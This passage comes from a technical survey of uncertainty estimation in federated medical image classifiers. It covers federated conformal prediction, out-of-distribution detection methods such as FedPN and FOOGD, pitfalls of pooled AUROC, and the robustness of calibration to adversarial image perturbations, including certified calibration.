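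A larger limitation is that the clients' data differed only in the calibration phase, so the experiments can't show whether FedWQ-CP keeps coverage high at every hospital when the hospitals have different patients. The experiments also involved no federated training. They put purely local thresholds at a disadvantage because a simulated client's skewed calibration cases did not resemble the shared test set, whereas a real hospital's calibration cases usually resemble its future patients.

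### Where the guarantee ends

A client that wants its own guarantee can run split conformal prediction on its own calibration cases. This is probably the best choice for a hospital with several hundred recent cases. A practice with nine cases could also reach 90% coverage on average, but one time in twenty its threshold would cover less than 72% of future cases in the long run.

Several newer methods let small clients use other clients' cases without assuming that clients differ only in class frequencies. Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity*, construct personalised sets for clients with more general differences. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) does so for clients with different kinds of input, although its guarantee holds only as the number of calibration cases grows. Wen,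 Simeone and Xing (2026), in *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee*, aim for coverage within groups chosen in advance, which can be clients, demographic groups or both. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Uncertainty Quantification for Federated Joint Shift*, address clients that differ at once in inputs, class frequencies and the relation between the two.

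These guarantees all depend on calibration cases that represent the new ones, at least after reweighting. A hospital that joins later with different patients therefore has no guarantee until it supplies its own calibration cases. The guarantees also depend on honest reports from the clients. Kang and colleagues found that even a small share of malicious clients can severely reduce coverage.

The same is true of a photograph of the tropical infection that none of the hospitals has recorded. If the infection is not among the model's classes, no prediction set can contain the right answer. The set can also be small. If the model gives "mole" a probability of 0.99, the threshold of 0.85 produces a set containing only "mole", just as it would for an ordinary mole.

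## Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

Like prediction sets, calibration measures do not reveal how a model treats the tropical infection. Suppose two classifiers give identical probabilities for every mole, melanoma and keratosis that the hospitals see. When shown the infection, one spreads its probability evenly over all the classes, while the other predicts "mole" with a confidence of 0.99. The two still have the same accuracy, F-ECE, log-likelihood and coverage, because all of these are averages over familiar cases. A hospital therefore cannot tell which classifier it has by testing on more familiar cases.

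A hospital therefore has to decide what the model should do with unfamiliar inputs, then test it on them separately.

### New diseases and new cameras

An input can be out-of-distribution (OOD) in two ways. *FOOGD* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls them semantic shift and covariate shift. Under semantic shift, the input, like the tropical infection, belongs to none of the classes the model can predict. Under covariate shift, the input belongs to a known class but looks different from the training data, like a melanoma photographed in poor light or with a new camera.

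The model should abstain on the infection and leave the case to a person, because every answer it could give is wrong. The melanoma in poor light still has a right answer, so the model should give one, with suitable confidence. If it correctly classifies 70% of such photographs, its average confidence on them should be 0.70. A model that abstained on every photograph from a new camera would make few mistakes, but it would be useless to a hospital that uses that camera.

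Covariate shift also differs from heterogeneity. *Is Heterogeneity Notorious?* distinguishes differences between clients during training from changes within one client at test time. For example, a hospital's test data can change when it replaces its camera, even if all the clients had identical data during training.

### Does "high uncertainty" have a correct value?

A sceptic could object that nobody can say how uncertain a model should be about the infection, which is not one of its ten classes. On familiar inputs, the correct confidence is how often the model is right. The model is never right about the infection, but its confidence can't be zero because the largest of ten softmax probabilities is always at least 0.10. Assigning equal probability to all ten conditions is also incorrect, since the patient has none of them.

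A hospital needs an uncertainty threshold above which it sends cases to a specialist, set so that most unfamiliar cases exceed it and few familiar ones do. Such a threshold exists if unfamiliar cases generally get higher uncertainty than familiar ones, whatever the exact values, and a test can check this.

The probability that a flagged case is unfamiliar depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. Suppose a threshold flags 90% of unfamiliar cases and 5% of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, it flags 90 of them along with 495 familiar cases, so 15% of the flagged cases are unfamiliar. If 1,000 of the 10,000 are unfamiliar, the figure is 67%. A hospital rarely knows in advance how many unfamiliar cases will arrive, so it is more realistic to require a method to rank unfamiliar cases as more uncertain than familiar ones than to require a correct probability.

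The objection doesn't apply to covariate shift, where the model can be right and its confidence can match how often it is.

### Unfamiliar to one client or to all

A melanoma is unfamiliar to a village practice that has never recorded one, but not to the federation. Kotelevskii and colleagues distinguish four cases and propose a different response to each:

| Case | Example at the practice | Response |
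| --- | --- | --- |
| Known locally | A typical mole | The local model answers |
| Ambiguous locally | A lesion that fits two familiar diagnoses | The local model abstains |
| Unknown locally, known to other clients | A melanoma | The global model answers |
| Unknown to all | The tropical infection | The system abstains |

Softmax entropy alone can't sort cases this way, so the local model needs separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

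Kotelevskii and colleagues don't send ambiguous cases to the global model, because they assume the local model is better on inputs it has enough data for. This assumption is reasonable under label skew, since the local model has learned the client's class frequencies. It is less safe at a practice with only 100 images, where the global model may be more accurate even on familiar lesions.

### Deferring first, then abstaining

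Their method, FedPN, has the model output a Dirichlet distribution over the possible lists of class probabilities. The distribution has one parameter per class, which works like a count of examples:

α_i = 1 + p(z) · f_i(z)

Here z is the list of features the network computes from the image, and f_i(z) is the predicted probability of class i. The density p(z) measures how common such features were in training. FedPN estimates it with a normalising flow, a network designed to compute densities. Where the density is close to zero, every parameter is close to 1, so all lists of probabilities are about equally plausible under the distribution.

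FedPN measures epistemic uncertainty by the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, and aleatoric uncertainty by the average entropy of the lists drawn from it. The table gives both for three invented photographs and three classes. (Epistemic values can be negative because this is the entropy of a continuous distribution. A value closer to zero means more uncertainty here.)

| Photograph | Density | Predicted probabilities | Parameters | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
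| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical mole | 100 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 91, 6, 6 | −4.8 | 0.43 |
| Ambiguous lesion | 100 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 51, 51, 1 | −5.2 | 0.73 |
| Unknown infection | 0 | any | 1, 1, 1 | −0.7 | 0.83 |

The infection has the highest aleatoric value as well as the highest epistemic one, so the order of the checks matters:

1. A network shared by all clients computes the features.
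2. The client's own density model and classification head give the local uncertainties. If epistemic uncertainty is low, the local model answers, or abstains if aleatoric uncertainty is high.
3. If local epistemic uncertainty is high, the case goes to the global density model and head. The global model answers unless its total uncertainty is high, in which case the system abstains.

FedPN builds on an earlier model, Natural Posterior Networks, whose training loss could confuse ambiguity with unfamiliarity. For an example of class y and K classes in total, Kotelevskii and colleagues show that this loss is approximately

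ln K + ln[ 1 + p(z) · (1/K − f_y(z)) / (1 + p(z) · f_y(z)) ]

If an image fits all K classes equally well, f_y(z) is 1/K and the second logarithm is zero, whatever the density is. Raising the density of such images then doesn't reduce the loss, so the model may treat them as unfamiliar. If f_y(z) is below 1/K, lowering the density reduces the loss, even though the image is in the training set. FedPN avoids this by training the density model separately to give high density to the features of all training images.

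Kotelevskii and colleagues checked whether their measures separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by shuffling the labels of the handwritten digits 5 to 9. As intended, only the aleatoric measure clearly distinguished these digits from those with correct labels.

The client has no unfamiliar examples for setting the threshold above which it defers to the global model. It therefore assumes that a fixed share of its held-out cases, typically 10%, are outliers, and sets the threshold so that this share scores above it. At that setting, the client will defer about 10% of familiar cases.

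### What deferral gained and lost

Kotelevskii and colleagues tested FedPN on seven image datasets, with 20 clients that each held images from two or three classes. The table shows accuracy in percent. Its "missing" classes are those that a client lacked but other clients had. MedMNIST-A, -C and -S contain medical images.

| Dataset | FedAvg, own classes | FedAvg, missing classes | FedPN local model, own classes | FedPN with deferral, own classes | FedPN with deferral, missing classes |
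| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 87.6 | 82.3 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 66.4 | 55.2 | 95.7 | 84.3 | 78.2 |
| MedMNIST-A | 58.1 | 47.5 | 99.0 | 96.2 | 94.9 |
| MedMNIST-C | 49.5 | 45.5 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 88.7 |
| MedMNIST-S | 38.9 | 34.8 | 90.7 | 86.9 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.6 | 23.3 | 75.1 | 59.1 | 28.8 |
| SVHN | 80.6 | 76.7 | 92.2 | 87.1 | 62.2 |

Ordinary personalised models did very badly on missing classes. FedPer, for example, had an accuracy of 0.6% on these classes in CIFAR-10 and 12.6% in MedMNIST-A. On an equal mixture of own and missing classes, FedPN was more accurate than FedAvg on six of the seven datasets. The exception was SVHN, where FedAvg's accuracy was 78.3% and FedPN's was 73.4%.

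Deferral probably doesn't explain all of these gains. The local models are almost never right about a class they have not seen, so nearly all of FedPN's correct answers on missing classes come from its global model. On MedMNIST-A, that global model must be right about 95% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the FedAvg baseline. Federated averaging produced both models, and it is unclear why FedPN's is so much better. The right way to measure the effect of deferral is to compare FedPN with its own global model.

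Deferral also lowered accuracy on the clients' own classes, by 11 points on FashionMNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. Deferral only changes the answers for images sent to the global model, so at least 16% of familiar CIFAR-10 images must have been sent there. Kotelevskii and colleagues attribute the poor CIFAR-10 results to the density model or the threshold. A weak global model could also explain them, since deferring an image doesn't help if the global model gets it wrong.

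These accuracies say nothing about the tropical infection, because every test image belonged to a class that some client had.

### Scores and metrics

Many detectors need no density model and simply compute a score from the logits. Confidence and predictive entropy are two such scores. A third is energy:

E = −ln Σ_i exp(z_i)

where the z_i are now the logits. Higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Unlike confidence and entropy, energy depends on the overall level of the logits. If one logit is 4.51 and nine are 0, the energy is −ln 100, or −4.61. Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy to −1.61.

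Researchers usually report AUROC and FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% detection. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of unfamiliar ones. Some papers swap the two groups and report, under the same name, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Higher AUROC and lower FPR95 are better.

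Both metrics can mislead when the server pools scores from several clients. Suppose that two clients have equally many familiar and unfamiliar cases, with these entropies:

| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Client B | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Each client separates its familiar and unfamiliar cases perfectly, for example with an entropy threshold of 0.4 at A and 1.0 at B, so its AUROC is 100%. When the server pools the cases, a quarter of all familiar-unfamiliar pairs combine a familiar case from B with an unfamiliar one from A. The familiar case has the higher entropy in these pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 75%.

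Pooling can also make useless detectors look good. Suppose every case at A has an entropy of 0.2 and every case at B an entropy of 0.8. Entropy then can't separate familiar from unfamiliar cases within either client, and the AUROC is 50% at both. But if 90% of familiar cases come from A and 90% of unfamiliar ones from B, the pooled AUROC is 90%, mostly because entropy shows which client a case came from.

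A federation should therefore compute AUROC within each client and average the results. Small clients make the average noisier, but unlike with F-ECE, they don't bias it. If the server needs a common threshold, each client can first convert its entropies to percentiles among its own familiar cases.

### Federated models have lower entropy on unfamiliar images

Chen and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and measured their entropy on OOD images. All five methods for training a global model produced lower entropy than central training. So did the three personalised methods, even though they were better calibrated on familiar images. Retraining a single head had reduced F-ECE but barely changed this entropy, probably because a client's data are all familiar and don't determine what the head should do on unfamiliar images.

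Chen and colleagues found that their ensemble method, APH, which uses many heads, increased entropy on unfamiliar images in all three comparisons they show, though they show results only for the first client. They tested models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They tested models trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, on ImageNet-O, a collection of unusual images. A plausible explanation is that heads trained from different starting points learn to agree on familiar images but not on others.

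However, Chen and colleagues report only how the entropies are distributed on unfamiliar images. They give no AUROC, so the results don't show how well entropy separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. For example, a central model with typical entropies of 0.5 on familiar images and 1.0 on unfamiliar ones would separate them no better than a federated model with 0.1 and 0.6.

On Tiny ImageNet, the model trained by FedDyn with APH had an accuracy of 12.1% and an F-ECE of 0.073. Its average confidence on familiar images can't differ from its accuracy by more than the F-ECE, so that confidence was at most 0.19. The model was very uncertain even about familiar images, so its high entropy on ImageNet-O is not evidence that it can detect unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives an average confidence of at least 0.83 on familiar images, so the higher entropy on SVHN is stronger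 evidence that the model can detect unfamiliar images.

Liao and colleagues measured separation directly. They divided the data among ten clients, used confidence as the score and tested the models on LSUN-C, a set of cropped pictures of scenes. FedRoD is a personalised method. The table gives AUROC:

| Training data | Method | α = 0.1 (most skew) | α = 0.5 | α = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
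| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 58.1% | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedRoD | 81.0% | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 67.2% | 70.9% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedRoD | 73.0% | 69.5% | 67.8% |

On CIFAR-10, strong skew reduced FedAvg's detection of unfamiliar inputs almost to chance. On CIFAR-100, detection was mediocre at every level of skew. Liao and colleagues write that personalised methods are generally worse at detection, but in their results FedRoD beats FedAvg at every level of skew on CIFAR-10 and at the highest level on CIFAR-100. It is therefore unclear whether personalisation harms detection.

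### Ensembles of whole models

Averaging several complete networks is a common way to expose epistemic uncertainty. Linsner, Adilova and colleagues (2021) tried several versions with 20 clients in *Approaches to Uncertainty Quantification in Federated Deep Learning*. They trained the models on CIFAR-10, took the unfamiliar images from SVHN and used entropy as the score. All but one of the models in the table used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

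| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One global model without dropout | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| One global model | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| Four global models, trained separately | 89.0% | 93.7% |
| Twenty local models that never share weights | 72.7% | 67.9% |
| Four groups of clients, each with its own global model | 83.4% | 86.0% |
| Four global models, with clients reassigned at random every round | 86.7% | 92.0% |
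| MC-dropout | 86.3% | 91.3% |
| SWAG | 87.1% | 92.4% |

MC-dropout continues to switch off random units during prediction, as in training, and averages several passes. SWAG records the mean and variance of each weight late in training, then draws several networks from the resulting normal distributions. SWAG needs extra communication only in the last round, when clients send twice as many numbers.

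Adding dropout to a single model improved AUROC by 18 points. Training four global models gave the best result, but it improved AUROC by only a further 1.3 points and took four times as much computation. Linsner and colleagues recommend SWAG for its accuracy and ease of use, although on this test it detected unfamiliar images no better than the single model with dropout. In their test on handwritten digits, with Japanese characters as the unfamiliar images, four global models raised AUROC from 90.9% to 92.7%, and SWAG raised it to 91.8%.

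All the clients had data from the same distribution, so these results don't show what happens under label skew. With label skew, an ensemble of local models would probably also be uncertain about diseases that are well represented in the federation's combined data. For example, the practice's model would classify a melanoma as a mole and the cancer centre's model would classify it as a melanoma, so the ensemble's prediction would be uncertain.

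### Learning what familiar data look like

Heterogeneity can also supply examples for training a detector. *Turning the Curse of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning into a Blessing* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) proposes FOSTER, in which a generator produces artificial examples of classes that a client lacks but other clients have. The client trains with these as unfamiliar examples in place of real OOD data, without seeing other clients' data. The paper reports AUROC gains of 1.4 to 2.9 points over the best earlier method on three datasets.

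FOSTER trains the practice's model to treat melanomas as unfamiliar. This helps if the practice then defers to a global model, but not if it rejects the case outright. Liao and colleagues instead aim to detect inputs from classes that no client has, without flagging classes that other clients have. In their comparison on LSUN-C, FOSTER had a lower AUROC than FedRoD in five of six settings.

In FOOGD, each client trains a small network to estimate the slope of the log density of features, which gives the direction in which familiar features become more common and how quickly they do so. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the slope at z is −z, so its size is 0 at the mean and 3 at three standard deviations from it. The server averages the clients' networks, and the system flags an input as unfamiliar if the size of the slope exceeds a threshold.

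A steep slope usually indicates low density, but the slope can also be flat where density is low. Suppose the familiar features form two equally large clusters around −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. Halfway between them, the slope is zero, although the density is about 1,500 times lower than at either centre. Averaging clients' slopes could cause a related error. If one client has only the left cluster and the other only the right one, their slopes at z are −(z + 4) and −(z − 4). The average is −z, which makes the empty middle look like the most familiar place. In practice, the server averages network weights over many rounds instead of slopes, so the error may be much smaller.

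FOOGD worked well in Liao and colleagues' experiments. The table gives AUROC on LSUN-C for the most skewed data (α = 0.1):

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg, using confidence | 58.1% | 67.2% |
| The same classifier, using FOOGD's slope | 88.5% | 82.9% |
| Full FOOGD, which also changes how the classifier trains | 91.2% | 91.4% |

The middle row is the most informative because only the score has changed. The FedAvg network's features still distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but its confidence mostly didn't reflect the difference. Liao and colleagues say the slope alone improves detection "slightly", which doesn't fit a gain of 30 points on CIFAR-10.

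Full FOOGD also handled covariate shift better, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with changed brightness from 65.4% to 73.7% at the same level of skew. Liao and colleagues measured only accuracy on these images, so their results don't show whether the model's confidence stayed calibrated.

Like FedPN's density model, FOOGD's slope depends on the features. If the network gives the tropical infection the same features as a mole, neither method can detect it.

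*FOCoOp* (2025) argues that FOSTER and FOOGD don't scale to large pretrained image-text models, and adapts federated prompt tuning to handle unfamiliar inputs. *Task Diversity in Bayesian Federated Learning* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Gaussian processes, Bayesian models whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the training data, and reports better OOD detection and calibration than earlier methods.

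*FedSDWC* (2025) claims the best detection results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its AUROC at α = 0.5 is 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and 79.8% on CIFAR-100, but Liao and colleagues report 96.5% and 86.4% for FOOGD. The figures are comparable only if both papers used the same unfamiliar images and similar networks.

### Does SVHN test novelty?

Chen et al. and Linsner et al. both use SVHN as unfamiliar data for models trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN's house numbers are new to a model trained on animals and vehicles, but the images also differ in framing and background. A detector could therefore succeed by recognising which dataset an image comes from, even if it cannot recognise unfamiliar objects in general.

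Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this effect for detectors fitted to examples of unfamiliar data. Such detectors are usually fitted on some images from an OOD dataset and tested on others from the same dataset. Lee and Kang instead kept the whole test dataset out of the fitting. For a linear detector that used the features of CIFAR-100 networks, average AUROC fell from 94.5% to 74.7%. A score that used no unfamiliar data reached 80.8%, so fitting had made the detector worse on new kinds of data. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate AUROC, but choosing it on the test dataset added 1.5 points.

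Lee and Kang studied central training, and their finding doesn't apply directly to entropy or FOOGD's slope, because neither is fitted to unfamiliar images. But such scores can respond to how the images were prepared. Two of Liao and colleagues' test sets contain scenes from the same collection, cropped in LSUN-C and shrunk in LSUN-R. The scenes are equally new to a CIFAR-10 model, yet FedAvg's AUROC at α = 0.1 was 58.1% on the cropped images and 77.0% on the shrunken ones.

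*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) used CLIP features to sort OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training data. SVHN was in the middle group for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best detectors changed with distance and with the type of network, so a detector that works on SVHN may not be the right one for a rare skin disease that looks much like a common one.

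For hospitals, a better test would leave one disease out of every client's training data and use photographs of it as the unfamiliar inputs. The cameras and patients would be the same as in training, so only the disease would be new. The hospitals should also test the detector on known diseases photographed with a camera that no client used in training. If it flags those photographs as often as those of the missing disease, it is probably responding to the unfamiliar camera.

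## Uncertainty on adversarial inputs

Attackers alter adversarial inputs on purpose, whereas inputs that show a new disease or come from a new camera reach a model by accident. This kind of attack, called evasion, leaves the model's weights unchanged, while poisoning interferes with training, as *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) explains. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) argues that evasion is the more practical threat, because poisoning attacks have less effect than claimed in large federations, even without a defence.

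Researchers limit the attacker to small changes. The attacker can replace an image x with any x + δ for which the size of the change, ‖δ‖, is at most a limit ε. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

An altered photograph of a melanoma still looks like a melanoma to a doctor and differs little from a familiar photograph. The model also has a correct label for it, unlike for the tropical infection. But an input can be both unfamiliar and adversarial, because an attacker can alter a photograph of the infection so that the model treats it as familiar.

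### The right answer or a warning

A hospital can require a model to diagnose altered photographs correctly, or to flag its answers to them as unreliable. Suppose again that an error counts as a loss of 1 and a human review as a loss of 0.25. If 100 altered photographs would all fool an unprotected model, the total loss is 100. A model that diagnoses them all correctly reduces the loss to 0, and one that flags them all reduces it to 25. Flagging is useful because the photographs still look ordinary, so a doctor will probably diagnose them correctly. It is much less useful in a phone app with no doctor to review them.

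It is reasonable to expect a model to report high uncertainty when it can't give the right answer. *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* (Charpentier, 2024) includes behaviour under adversarial changes among the properties that uncertainty estimates should have. However, calibration alone doesn't determine the correct confidence. Suppose that, among photographs given a confidence of 0.80, a model is right on 80% of ordinary ones and 20% of altered ones. Its accuracy on these photographs is 74% if a tenth are altered and 50% if half are. The attacker chooses the share, so whoever deploys the model can't calibrate for it in advance.

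### Why the model can be confidently wrong

An input change just large enough to flip a model's answer leaves its confidence low, but a slightly larger change can make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) tested whether uncertainty reveals altered inputs, using models that output a Dirichlet distribution, as FedPN does. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages, over different thresholds, the share of flagged inputs that are altered. With equal numbers of altered and original inputs, random guessing scores 50%, and the lowest possible score is about 31%.

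| Model and dataset | Change of 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PostNet, MNIST | 57.7% | 83.4% | 90.5% | 50.1% |
| PriorNet, MNIST | 67.7% | 97.1% | 96.7% | 82.9% |
| PostNet, Segment | 95.6% | 47.0% | 42.3% | 82.7% |
| PriorNet, Segment | 86.7% | 38.0% | 31.3% | 31.5% |

On MNIST, detection improves and then gets worse as the changes grow, as one would expect if larger changes move the input past the point of greatest uncertainty. PriorNet's scores of about 31% on Segment mean that it was more certain about nearly all the altered inputs than about the originals. These attacks were designed only to change the predicted class, not to evade an uncertainty check.

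A hospital could try flagging unusually low uncertainty instead. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) tested this reversed rule but warns that it is not a defence, because using it requires knowing that the attack made the model very confident. The rule would also flag the easiest ordinary cases.

Methods designed specifically to detect adversarial inputs also have a poor record. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) showed how to bypass ten of them, and many failed even when the attacker didn't know which detector was in use.

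### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

An entropy threshold turns a classifier into a detector that rejects uncertain inputs and classifies the rest. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a good detector of this kind would also provide a robust classifier.

Suppose a detector is robust to changes of up to 8 levels per colour value. This means that it classifies the original photograph correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within 8 levels of it. The following classifier is then robust to changes of up to 4 levels:

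1. Run the detector on the photograph. If it gives an answer, use that answer.
2. If it rejects the photograph, search all images within 4 levels for one that it accepts, and use the answer for that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

If the attacker has changed a photograph by at most 4 levels, the search always succeeds, because the original is within 4 levels of the changed version and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so the detector's answer for it is also correct.

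Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust up to 4 levels into a detector that is robust up to 8 by rejecting every photograph that has a differently classified image within 4 levels. This detector may reject some unaltered photographs.

Tramèr used the result to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy for changes of size 2.9 (the square root of the summed squared changes). That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. For 12 of 14 detectors, the claims implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed for the detector.

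The theorem does not prove that detection is impossible or that any of the 12 claims is false. The search in step 2 is intractable for neural networks, so nobody can use it to build a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that the claims are still suspicious, because the construction needs no extra training data, and robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. Detection is also easier than robust classification in that it covers changes twice as large. The proof applies only to inputs close to a familiar one, so it does not limit how well a model can detect the tropical infection.

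### When the uncertainty is the target

An attacker may target a model's uncertainty estimate rather than its predicted class. *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that lower the uncertainty, so that the system accepts an input a person should have checked, from attacks that raise it, which send reviewers many cases that don't need review.

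Suppose a hospital sends photographs to reviewers when the model's uncertainty is above a threshold, and this normally flags 5% of 10,000 photographs, or 500. If an attacker raises the uncertainty of 1,000 of them above the threshold, the reviewers get those 1,000 plus 5% of the other 9,000, or 1,450 in all. The attacker doesn't need to know any correct diagnoses, and the model's accuracy stays the same if its predicted classes don't change.

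Bayesian models are vulnerable too. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) raised a model's entropy on familiar handwritten digits and lowered it on unfamiliar images from another dataset, notMNIST. Lowering it was harder, but a large enough change to the images almost erased the difference in entropy between the two groups.

Ledda and colleagues measure this vulnerability by the uncertainty span, which is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce for an input:

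span(x) = max H(f(x + δ)) − min H(f(x + δ)), over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A small span isn't enough to make a model useful. One that always gives the base rate has a span of zero.

### Does adversarial training protect uncertainty?

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on altered versions of its examples. Ledda and colleagues argue that it also protects uncertainty, without any special defence. They consider two classes, where z is the true probability of one class and β is how far an attacker can shift the model's output. Ordinary training leads the model to output z. Adversarial training settles at

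α = z − β(2z − 1)

For z = 0.90 and β = 0.20, the output is 0.74. The model is underconfident on unaltered inputs, so an attacker must raise its confidence by more to make it overconfident.

The attacker can still shift the output from 0.74 to 0.94, above the correct value of 0.90, which weakens this argument. The protection therefore depends on how much adversarial training reduces β, which the theorem doesn't cover.

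Ledda and colleagues attacked 23 adversarially trained models, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 out of a possible 2.30, excluding one model whose result they consider unreliable. Most models were underconfident before the attack. After an attack that lowered uncertainty, only five of the CIFAR-10 models and half of the ImageNet models were overconfident on average.

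Some of this resistance comes with severe underconfidence. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest reliable span had an accuracy of 86%, but its average confidence on unaltered images was about 39 points below that. A hospital using such a model would review far too many cases. It could raise the confidence with a temperature below 1, but this would probably widen the span too.

None of the 23 models had standard training, so they can't be used to measure how much adversarial training helped. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of training under four attacks that change the confidence but not the predicted class. The table gives ECE, computed with the same number of predictions in each bin.

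| Dataset | Training | No attack | Worst of the four attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Ordinary | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Adversarial | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet, limit 2/255 | Ordinary | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, limit 2/255 | Adversarial | 9.0% | 13.5% |

Adversarial training helped greatly on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it made the model's calibration more stable but worse, since its calibration error without an attack was higher than the ordinary model's under the worst attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also found that attacks on entropy exposed poor calibration in an adversarially trained model that had seemed robust to standard attacks.

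Attacks can also hide unfamiliar inputs. Ledda and colleagues mixed familiar CIFAR-10 images with images from ten new classes and lowered each model's uncertainty on the new ones. For five of six adversarially trained models, AUROC fell from 82–84% to 64–68%. For the sixth, it fell from 84% to 35%, so the model was usually more certain about the new classes than about the familiar ones.

### Guarantees for the worst case

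Testing a model against known attacks can't rule out a stronger attack. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every change to an input up to a given size. Emde and colleagues start from certificates for single predictions, which guarantee that the predicted class stays the same and the confidence remains between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They obtain these certificates by classifying many noisy copies of an image (100,000 in their main evaluation) and combining the results.

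The worst possible Brier score for whether the predictions are correct follows directly. The attacker does the most damage by lowering the confidence of every correct prediction to l and raising that of every wrong one to u:

certified Brier score = (1/N) · [ Σ_correct (1 − l)² + Σ_wrong u² ]

The worst ECE is harder to find than the worst Brier score, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. For example, a bin might hold one correct and one wrong prediction, each with confidence limits of 0.41 and 0.59. The Brier score is worst when the correct prediction has a confidence of 0.41 and the wrong one 0.59. These average 0.50, which matches the accuracy, so the ECE is zero. Raising both to 0.59 gives an ECE of 0.09. Emde and colleagues search for the worst combination numerically, but the search can miss it, so they call the result an approximate certificate.

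They also propose adversarial calibration training, which trains the model on inputs altered to harm its calibration. The table gives the approximate worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.50 corresponds to changing every colour value by about 2 levels out of 255.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training | Better of two kinds of calibration training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
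| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

Calibration training helps at the larger radii, but a worst-case error of 41% is far too high for a doctor to rely on the stated confidence. The figures exclude images whose predicted class the method can't certify. On ImageNet, the improvement was only 1–2%.

Emde and colleagues trained their models centrally, but a federation could compute the certified Brier score the same way as the ordinary one. The main obstacle is probably the computation needed to classify so many copies of every image.

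### What federation adds

Every client holds the global model, so anyone who controls a client can study the model in full before altering inputs meant for another client, whereas a company that runs a central service can keep its weights secret. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* notes that inputs that fool one network often fool others of similar design, so personalisation probably offers little protection.

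The defence therefore has to come largely from training. In federated adversarial training, each client trains on altered versions of its own examples and the server averages the models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *CalFAT* that label skew made earlier versions unstable and less accurate. Like FedLC, their method lowers the logits of locally rare classes during training. It does this by adding the logarithm of each class's frequency at the client to that class's logit. The table compares CalFAT with the best of six other methods in each column. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks.

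| Dataset | Unaltered images, best other method | Unaltered images, CalFAT | AutoAttack, best other method | AutoAttack, CalFAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.4% | 64.7% | 22.5% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.9% | 44.6% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| SVHN | 58.4% | 84.2% | 31.6% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet subset | 34.3% | 49.9% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

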